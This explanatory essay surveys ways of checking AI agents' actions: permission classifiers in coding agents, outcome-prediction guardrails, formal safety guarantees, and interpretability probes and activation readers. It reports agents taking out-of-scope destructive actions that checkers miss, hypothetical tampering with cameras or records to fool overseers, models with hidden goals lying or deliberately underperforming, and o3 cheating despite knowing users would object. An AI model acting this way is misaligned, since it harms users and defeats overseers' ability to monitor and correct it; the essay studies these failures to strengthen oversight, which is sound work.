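Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this with 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or clean up files and branches. Some requests named their target exactly, while others were vague, such as a remark that some old jobs "could use attention". The system also held similar items that the agent was not supposed to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these affected an item outside the permitted set. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81%.

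Part of the gap between 81% and 17% comes from actions that never reached the classifier. The agent made 93 of its 253 changes by editing project files, which auto mode approves by design. Of the actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Much of the rest of the gap comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so someone had already objected to each one. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they caution against comparing the two rates directly.

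A later experiment suggests a more basic reason, which is that the information needed to judge an action is often missing. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the 128 tasks again on newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions. Across the three agents, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. For instance, one user asked an agent to remove old experiment files. The answer key allowed removing only that user's own files, but the request didn't say so. A careful human given the same material could have made the same mistake.

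Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which items the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. (The starting figure differs from 13 in 24 because the checker's verdicts vary from run to run.) Using a more capable model as the checker had not produced a similar gain for the other two products. The checks had added little because the agents and their checkers lacked the same information. When the agents also received the added sentence, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs.

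These sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A hospital manager who asks for duplicate referrals to be removed is unlikely to add that two referrals for the same patient are duplicates only if they concern the same complaint. She may not think of this condition until she sees a deletion that ignores it.

Even a checker that has the full rules can miss a violation if it can't tell what a command affects. In a version of the test that used the same checking procedure for nine models, the checkers had the full rules but not the results of the agent's earlier commands. They missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations, because the command gave only a job number. When they also had those results, they missed 4%. Withholding results to guard against planted instructions can therefore make a checker miss more violations.

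Auto mode now avoids part of this trade-off by having its own software collect some facts for the classifier. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software checks whether there is any and tells the classifier. Anthropic also has the classifier block certain sweeping deletions when the conversation doesn't make clear what they would delete. Hospital software could similarly fetch referral 20417 itself and show the checker whether a matching record exists. Each such addition shifts the check from the command itself toward the situation around it.

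### Harm spread over several steps

A checker that judges actions one at a time can approve a harmful sequence even if it has the right facts about every action. *AgentHazard* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate computers, focuses on cases where each step looks reasonable but the steps together cause harm. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a system of hand-written rules for single actions flagged none of the attacks of this kind, because every step satisfied its rule.

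It can also happen without an attacker. Suppose the manager complains that the records system is slow, and the hospital agent moves referrals with no activity for a year into an archive, a step anyone can reverse. A week later the manager asks the agent to save storage, and it sets the archive to keep records for 30 days instead of ten years. That would be sensible if the archive held only closed cases. A month later, the system empties the archive, and the patients who were still waiting disappear from the list. The agent never issued a delete command. To object to the new setting, a checker would have needed to know what was in the archive and predict what the system would do with it.

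## Checking the predicted outcome

To object to the archive setting, a checker has to predict its effects. In this kind of check, the checker predicts what an action will do, scores the prediction for harm, compares the score with a limit, and falls back on a safe option if the score exceeds it. For the hospital's archive, it might predict that the system will erase every record older than 30 days. The score could be the probability that a waiting patient loses their place, and the limit could be one in a thousand. The fallback would be to keep the old setting and tell the manager.

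Checking the predicted outcome requires a world model that covers the archive, a definition of harm, a limit that somebody has chosen, and a safe fallback. The hospital's software can usually fall back on doing nothing, but a machine in motion can't. The clearest examples of outcome checks come from engineers who build such machines.

### Machines with well-understood physics

"Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). For example, a fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a checker tests whether the result is in order and has the same items as the original. If the result fails either test, a slow program known to be correct sorts the original list.

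A sorted list can be inspected before it is used, but a controller's output is a movement, so the checker has to judge it by its predicted result. Suppose a complex controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and a simple, trusted controller can right the pole from any lean below 15 degrees. Before each movement, the switching logic predicts the resulting lean. If the prediction is 10 degrees, the complex controller carries on. If it is 16 degrees, the simple controller takes over while it can still right the pole. This check doesn't require any information about why the complex controller chose the movement.

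Sha's argument also applies to the problem of two checkers that make the same mistakes. According to Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, dividing the development effort among different versions of a program can raise or lower a system's reliability. Having a simple core that reliably performs the critical functions matters more.

The F-16 fighter has a similar safeguard, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. To prevent one, the system needs the aircraft's position, which comes from satellite positioning, and the height of the ground, which comes from a digital terrain map.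 It also needs a prediction of how the aircraft will move and a manoeuvre that will save it, which is to roll upright and pull up.

According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the system projects the flight path over the terrain and starts the recovery at the last instant. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so waiting that long reduces false alarms. Air Combat Command's design requirements include activating only when necessary. The limit therefore depends on the fallback, since the pilot keeps control for as long as the recovery would still clear the ground.

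Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that crews completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours during one series of flight tests. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. One was an allied pilot who had passed out during a training manoeuvre, according to the same magazine. Saves like that are about the most convincing evidence a checker can have, because there is little doubt about what would have happened otherwise. But we can't get a miss rate or a false alarm rate from saves alone. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of such fatal crashes, which is the developer's own figure.

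Auto GCAS has a map of the ground but no information about other aircraft, so it can't predict a mid-air collision. Its developers built a separate system to do that.

Computer scientists have applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, where a "shield" removes unsafe actions from the learning program's choices. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crosses a slippery grid next to lava. Before training, software uses a model of the grid to calculate how likely the agent is to ever fall in after each move if it then acts as safely as possible. The shield forbids moves whose risk is above a threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) reports that shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones in all its experiments. The method requires someone to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. This is easy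 for a grid with lava, but the 2017 paper names the requirement as the method's main downside.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems in general. They argue that testing alone can't provide it because testers may miss a serious failure. They draw a comparison with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

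Their proposal has three parts: a mathematical world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model, as the hospital example shows. Suppose the model's only variable is the number of open referral records, and the specification says that this number must not rise. If the agent plans to delete every record, the verifier can correctly prove that the plan meets the specification. If the model also included the patients, whether each had been treated, and whether anyone would book an appointment for them, it would predict that the same plan leaves thousands of people untreated. The first specification could not have said that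 no untreated patient may lose their place, because the first model did not include patients.

Critics object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and his co-authors give four replies. First, a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee. Second, although they doubt anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and readably, a world model can list a range of possible behaviours, and the plan must then be safe under all of them. Third, an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. Fourth, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

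The argument from dangerous AIs has a gap, because an AI can carry out a plan reliably if it predicts only the things the plan depends on. The hospital agent has to know how the database will respond to a delete command, but not how the deletion will affect patients, which is what a safety check needs to predict.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme that Dalrymple designed around these ideas. It started in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. It has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme dropped plans to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast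 that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), its new director, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

The programme now concentrates on tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for systems that act on the physical world, though the first-round projects continue. It did not cite a failure of world models as a reason for the changes. But software is much easier to model than a hospital, and the programme ends in 2027. The revised plan still includes, as possible applications, healthcare triage and automated systems that pair a main controller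 with a monitor and a backup, much as Sha proposed.

### When several world models fit the evidence

A checker may have several theories about the world and no way to be sure which is right. Suppose it has three theories about the hospital's archive and has to check whether shortening the storage period will cause any patient to lose their place.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true |
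|---|---|---|
| The archive holds only closed cases | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| It holds a few open cases, with copies elsewhere | 0.25 | 2% |
| It holds many patients who are still waiting | 0.05 | 60% |

Weighting each harm figure by the probability of its theory gives 0.07% + 0.5% + 3%, or about 3.6%. If the limit is 5%, a checker that uses this average approves the change. A cautious checker that still counts the third theory as plausible has to use that theory's figure of 60%, so it blocks the change.

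In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out when the cautious figure is an upper bound on the real risk. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The real risk can't be higher than the most worried member's estimate, so the committee acts only when that member accepts the risk. The committee also needs a rule for ignoring members whose theories fit the evidence badly.

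Their rule ranks the theories from most to least probable, given the evidence so far. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1. In the archive case, the third theory stays if α is 0.05 or less, and the second stays if α is about 0.26 or less. The bound is then

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept.

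The guarantee holds at every moment and for every action with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is smaller than δ times the probability the checker initially gave the true theory. Suppose the checker initially gave each of the three theories a probability of one third. For a 90% guarantee, δ is 0.1, so α must be below 0.033 and the third theory stays. To drop it, the checker would need an α above 0.05, which would weaken the guarantee to below 85%.

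The proof depends on showing that evidence rarely makes the true theory much less probable. Let W be 1 divided by the true theory's current probability. Each new observation multiplies W by the observation's probability under all the theories together, divided by its probability under the true theory. Since the true theory generates the observations, this ratio averages at most 1, so W doesn't rise on average. Bengio and his co-authors compare W to a share price. If the price had more than a one in ten chance of ever rising tenfold, an investor could buy now, sell at that point and expect a profit, which is impossible if the price doesn't rise on average. The same reasoning applied to a rise by a factor of 1/δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its starting value. That limit is above α, so the rule always keeps the true theory,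 and the highest harm figure among the theories kept is at least the true one.

A cautious checker that blocks the change can gather evidence and may later allow it. Suppose that one archived record in ten belongs to a waiting patient under the third theory, and almost none do under the other two. If the checker opens 20 records at random and finds only closed cases, the probability of the third theory falls from 5% to about 0.6%. With α at 0.03, the rule drops that theory, and the cautious figure falls from 60% to 2%.

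The bound holds only if the true theory is on the checker's list from the start, with a probability above zero. A list of theories that all leave out the patients doesn't meet this condition, however long it is. The checker also has to calculate the probabilities correctly, which is rarely feasible for rich theories. The 2024 paper leaves open how to approximate these calculations safely, how to find the most worrying plausible theory quickly enough, and how to keep the checker from rejecting nearly everything.

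The last problem showed up in the paper's experiment. A simulated agent chose among ten options that gave varying rewards, and an unusually large reward caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one using the plain average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The guarantee is a real mathematical result, but this experiment gives little reason to expect a practical advantage over averaging.

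Another difficulty is that the checker learns about harm from records, which an agent can alter. Suppose the hospital counts a patient as harmed when a complaint appears in their file. While the complaints system works, the theory that deletion harms patients and the theory that deletion produces complaints predict the same data. If the agent deletes the files, the complaints are lost too, and the evidence starts to favour the wrong theory. The 2024 paper argues that a small enough α will probably keep both theories on the list until someone first tampers with the records. If the correct theory treats tampering as harmful, the checker can block that first attempt.

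### Errors that build up

Small risks add up over many actions. In the experiment, the agent often died even when the guardrail used the true theory and limited the risk to 10% per action. An agent that took a 10% risk 25 times would have a 93% chance of dying. Dalrymple and his co-authors give a similar formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee covering n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.1%, that bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. An F-16's recovery is over quickly, but the harm from the hospital's archive took more than a month to appear.

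Proponents don't dispute this arithmetic. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) discusses one response, which is to set a total risk budget and divide it among the actions. If the hospital will accept a 1% chance of serious harm over 1,000 actions, an equal split allows each action to add 0.001%. The checker must then tell a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.01%, often for actions that nobody has tried. A budget also doesn't help if the checker ignores earlier actions when it predicts the effect of the next one. For example, moving inactive referrals to the archive was harmless until the agent changed how long the archive kept them.

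### Who makes the prediction

An agent that predicts the outcome of its own plan will carry its false beliefs into the prediction. A separate predictor helps only if it doesn't share those beliefs. It also creates a new risk, because the agent might learn which plans are more harmful than the predictor estimates. The 2024 paper lists this risk as an open problem.

LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a predictor that has no goals of its own. Its proposal, called Scientist AI, appeared in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and the 2026 paper sets out a formal safety argument for it. The main component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish facts from claims. If the manager wrote that the archive holds only closed cases, the data record that she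 wrote it, and the Predictor has to estimate how likely it is that she was right. Developers often train assistants on users' approval, which could teach a model to call a plan safe because users like to hear that. The Predictor's training avoids this incentive because it never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it.

Ordinary, inspectable code around the Predictor turns its estimates into a check. The code gets the Predictor's estimates of how likely a specified harm is if the system goes ahead and if it holds back. It blocks the action if going ahead raises the odds of harm by more than a set factor. This assumes that holding back is safe. Where it isn't, as in an aircraft, the designers have to supply a cautious default. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same procedure for an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and recommends adding other controls that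 are at least partly independent of the Predictor.

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the risk of a chosen harm beyond a set limit even with the guardrail in place. It has the form

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

If untrained Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and his co-authors argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They also expect C to be small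 because training doesn't reward causing harm.

The theorem follows in a few lines, so the argument rests on those two estimates, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. The example's independence assumption, which the theorem doesn't need, is also doubtful, because one false belief, such as that archived patients have all had treatment, could cause thousands of errors in the same direction. To test the argument, the paper proposes training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would show that R is not small and the argument is wrong.

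Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only hidden goals in the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the argument doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor. An honest Predictor with no data about the archive's contents could still approve emptying it. The paper also doesn't provide a finished method for separating facts from claims in the training data, only the requirements that method must meet.

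A predictor's reports can also differ from what its network represents. In the Scientist AI design, the Predictor's explanations consist of plain-language statements, each with a probability, so that people can examine them. But Bengio and his co-authors accept that the network might contain beliefs that it can't express this way. The check also depends on the Predictor using "waiting patient" to refer to the same people the hospital does, which can't be determined from a probability of harm.

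## Checking what the system's stored representations mean

Suppose the hospital agent's activations include a quantity that it uses whenever it plans to shorten the waiting list. The quantity might represent the number of people waiting for treatment or the number of open rows in a database table. These numbers normally rise and fall together, so an agent that tracks people and an agent that tracks rows will take the same actions and make the same forecasts. The numbers differ only when a record disappears while its patient is still waiting. A checker has to look inside the network to tell the two agents apart before that happens.

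### Translating between two sets of concepts

A system's ontology is the set of objects and states it uses to model the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) asked what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its ontology with a better one. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that clearly corresponds to an atom, so the agent can no longer tell whether it is meeting its goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

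De Blanc's remedy was to search for a translation between the states of the agent's new model and those of its old one. With a good translation, the agent should be able to translate a state from either model into the other, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly the prediction it would have made directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new center position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent's goal was therefore still to stand at the right-hand end.

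The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it reaches an end, which fixes that part of the translation. The hospital agent may have no sensor except the database. A model made of people and one made of database rows would then predict the same readings, so de Blanc's test couldn't distinguish between them.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use "ontology identification" to mean working out how a system's learned model of the world corresponds to a human one. They regard it as a crucial part of the broader problem of getting a system to report what it knows when its ordinary outputs don't show it.

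### The diamond and the camera

In one example, an AI operates the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't follow what the machinery does. The AI's predictor takes the camera's footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the actions whose footage they would rate highly.

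Some actions would produce excellent footage by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. The people rating the footage can't detect either. But the predictor predicted the footage correctly, so something in its internal computation presumably represented the fact that the camera would stop showing what was in the room.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, an extra piece of network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The obvious way to train it is on cases simple enough that people are sure of the answer, hoping it will also be right in cases they can't follow. Two different kinds of reporter could answer the training cases correctly. A direct translator finds the parts of the predictor that stand for the diamond and converts them into an answer. A human simulator works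 out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

The hospital could train a reporter to say whether a patient is still waiting, using answers from a clerk who reads the database.

| State of the record | Truth | Clerk and human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, no treatment yet | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting |
| Closed after treatment | Not waiting | Not waiting | Not waiting |
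| Deleted before treatment | Waiting | Not waiting | Waiting |

If the training data contain only open records and properly closed ones, both reporters get every answer right, so the data do not favour the translator. Adding deleted records with the clerk's labels would favour the simulator, because it would reproduce the clerk's mistakes and score higher than the translator.

Better labels help up to a point. Someone could tamper with the camera in a way that fools other people, then label the footage truthfully. A reporter that imitates the people who were fooled would then score worse. A reporter that imitates a better-informed person would still score well, but it would fail when the AI used a trick that no person understands.

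Training could also penalise complicated reporters, since a simulator has to contain a model of human beliefs and a translator needs only a dictionary. But if the predictor's model is large and unfamiliar enough, the dictionary may be more complicated than the model of human beliefs. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising slow reporters, because a translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. For every penalty they tried, though, they could construct a case in which it failed to rule out a bad reporter.

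"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a method as soon as there is one plausible case in which it fails, so its argument doesn't estimate how often real training would produce a simulator, which predicts what a human would answer instead of reporting what the system knows. The argument does show that a perfect score on human labels can't rule out a simulator.

### Probes trained on labelled examples

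In practice, the simplest reporter is a linear probe. It takes the list of activations h at one layer of the network, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

The probe's weights w and constant b come from training on labelled examples. A probe takes little compute to run, and it can detect information that never appears in the model's output.

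Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the written reasoning of four models. On school-level problems, the three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their reasoning never corrected the error. A probe that read the activations behind the final answers distinguished these runs from runs with correct reasoning. Given one run of each, it scored the planted-error run higher at least 99.8% of the time, and at least 99.6% on a harder set of problems.

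Two other findings suggest that the probe was picking up a sign that the model had detected the error, and not just the corrupted text. The activations differed between runs that recovered from the error and runs that did not, although both contained corrupted reasoning. The researchers also took the average difference in activations between planted-error and normal runs. Adding it to a model's activations made the model better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made the model worse.

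Training a probe to detect "still waiting" would require patient files labelled as waiting or treated. In most files, waiting patients have open records and treated patients have closed ones, so the probe could learn to detect open records instead and score equally well. Its trainers would have to find files where the record's status doesn't match the patient's, such as those of treated patients whose records nobody closed.

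Even a probe that had learned the right property might not reveal what the agent cares about. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, probes detect what a network encodes, which may not be what it uses. The hospital agent could accurately represent which patients are untreated and still plan by counting rows, much as o3 could say that users would object to its cheating and cheat anyway.

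### Looking for truth without labels

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, they write one statement that answers "Yes", x⁺, and another that answers "No", x⁻. They run both through the model and fit a probe p to the activations so as to minimise the average of

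[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term penalizes the probe for giving 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. Before fitting, the method also removes the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" statements, so that the probe can't just learn to tell the two words apart.

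Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy this objective perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, even one unrelated to truth. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" statement and 0 to the "No" statement when the patient's surname begins with M, and the reverse otherwise. The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe has no information about who is waiting.

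A related theorem covers imperfect probes. Swapping a probe's two probabilities on any set of questions reverses its answers to those questions but leaves both terms of the loss unchanged. So for any probe and any pattern of answers, there is a probe with exactly the same loss that gives those answers.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but training isn't guaranteed to find them. A linear probe can use the surname only if the network represents it in a suitable form. The method's result depends on which features stand out most in the activations, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction may not be knowledge. Consistency also can't separate the candidates that matter most in the hospital: whether a patient is waiting, whether the table has a row for them, and whether a clerk would believe that they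 are waiting. This is because "yes" and "no" exclude each other for all three.

### Asking the model about its own activations

Asking the agent what its "waiting list" stands for would be much simpler, but the checker couldn't be sure the answer was true. Claude, for example, described carrying a 1 in a sum it had worked out differently. Lindsey (2025) addressed this problem by planting a known representation in a model and asking the model about it (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*).

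Lindsey obtained a representation of "bread", for instance, by recording a Claude model's activations when someone asked it to talk about bread and subtracting its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the bread representation to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. The model succeeded only if it reported an injected thought, identified the concept, and noticed the injection before writing anything from which it could have guessed the concept.

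At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to notice a thought. A tendency to say "yes" when disturbed doesn't seem to explain this, because the same injections didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. Random patterns had to be stronger before the model detected them, and it then detected them in 9 of 100 trials. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without an explanation of the set-up, just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

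Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how internal tampering can mislead such reports. Lindsey forced an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally, the model replied that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had also inserted a representation of the word into the model's activations earlier in the conversation, the model more often replied that the word was intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. The model therefore drew on its earlier activations when it answered, but didn't detect that they had been altered.

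*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the effect, again finding moderate detection rates with no false alarms. It attributes the ability mostly to the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant. The paper also discusses a replication by Lederman and Mahowald on openly available models, which could often tell that something was odd but made up what it was.

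*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reviews two other doubts. Singh and colleagues argue that a general ability to detect anomalies would produce the same results. Hahami and colleagues found that simple yes-or-no versions of the test partly measure a shift towards answering "yes", although a harder version using ten sentences still showed an effect. The 2026 paper counts anomaly detection as introspection, provided the report depends on the internal state in the right way.

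The difference between noticing an anomaly and reading a meaning matters for the hospital, because an agent that has always counted rows has nothing unusual to notice. Training might help, since *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a fairly small model that learned to name injected concepts, including ones absent from its training. But to train a model to report what its ordinary representations mean, developers would need many examples whose meaning they already knew.

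### Turning activations into text

Other tools use a separate model to read the activations. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations in place of some of the words in its prompt, along with a question about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained an oracle on questions with known answers, such as what instructions the other model had received or which words came just before or after. It then tested the oracle on information that was absent from the text the other model was processing.

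Hospital staff could ask an oracle whether the agent's quantity stands for people or rows. Oracles seem well suited to choosing between listed answers. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) had oracles look for a secret word that developers had trained into a model but that never appeared in its output. When an auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one gave the highest accuracy and the best indication of when to trust the answer.

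A lie detector can have good average scores and still miss most lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports using an oracle to detect lies told by eight models with hidden goals. For every model, the oracle scored a lie above an honest answer at least 80% of the time. But with the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 2%, it caught only 18 of the 282 lies told by a model that was secretly underperforming at mathematics. For each of the other seven models, it caught between 13% and 99% of the lies.

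*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles also invent things, give vague answers and are hard to evaluate. Evaluation is hard partly because of text inversion, in which the oracle works out what text the model was reading and answers from that. For example, if the agent's instructions define the waiting list as the number of open records, an oracle that reports "open records" may have recovered the instruction without finding out what the quantity the agent stores actually tracks. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tests, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the tool could learn from the input text alone.

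The newest tools of this kind are natural language autoencoders, which describe activations without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. One model turns a set of activations into a few short paragraphs, and another tries to rebuild the activations from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which the researchers measure as

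1 − (rebuilding error) / (error from always guessing the average activations).

After initial training on text summaries, the autoencoders on three Claude models started with scores of around 0.3 to 0.4 and later reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect score.

Anthropic has used these autoencoders to audit new models. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's text suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on that, and a separate method of tracing influences through the network supported this account.

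### Whether the text is true

A text can be false and still allow an activation to be rebuilt accurately. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation while wrongly describing what it does. A hospital file number similarly picks out one patient without describing the illness. In support of this, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that autoencoders given different starting texts rebuilt activations about equally well, even though some gave much less plausible explanations than others. With ordinary starting texts, the explanations became less plausible during training.

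Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations against the text the model was reading and found many false claims. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring points in the text were also more reliable. They recommend reading the explanations for themes. This comparison can only test claims about the text, so it can't test a claim that the agent is thinking of rows.

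In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) devised tests with known answers that a small model, Qwen3-8B, couldn't reliably give. They asked it for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 wordings, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the original text. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain information that is in the model but that it can't otherwise output. The same test would provide weaker evidence with the strongest models, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

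Every score rose over the first 100 rounds of training, but some then fell even as the rebuilding continued to improve. Rewarding true claims in a short final phase made the explanations more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the explanations vague.

One test came close to measuring what the hospital needs to know. Bazzani and Mossing showed the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they checked whether the explanations revealed that the mark had misled it. They knew that it had because they had also run the question without the mark. Neither longer training nor their redesigned autoencoders clearly improved the score on this test. One possible reason, they suggest, is that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other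 circumstances. The hospital needs that kind of information to tell whether the agent would change its plan if a patient lost their record but still needed treatment.

### Trying the tool on a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity that seemed to track social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar failures in AI research, where several methods find plausible structure in networks with random weights. In the paper's demonstration, a probe reading the activations of an untrained language model could partly distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones.

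A random network can pass such a test because it still turns different words into different activations. If a "still waiting" probe worked as well on a randomised copy of the hospital agent as on the trained one, its success would show only that the text about waiting patients differs from the text about treated ones. A checker can correct for this by running the same analysis on both networks and attributing only the difference in results to training.

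This comparison would also be a useful test of autoencoders, because an explanation that names the topic of a text might be recoverable from random activations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient for methods that show which inputs influenced an output. The same holds here, because a probe could do far better on the trained agent and still have learned to find rows.

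### Does interpreting a system assume that it is sane?

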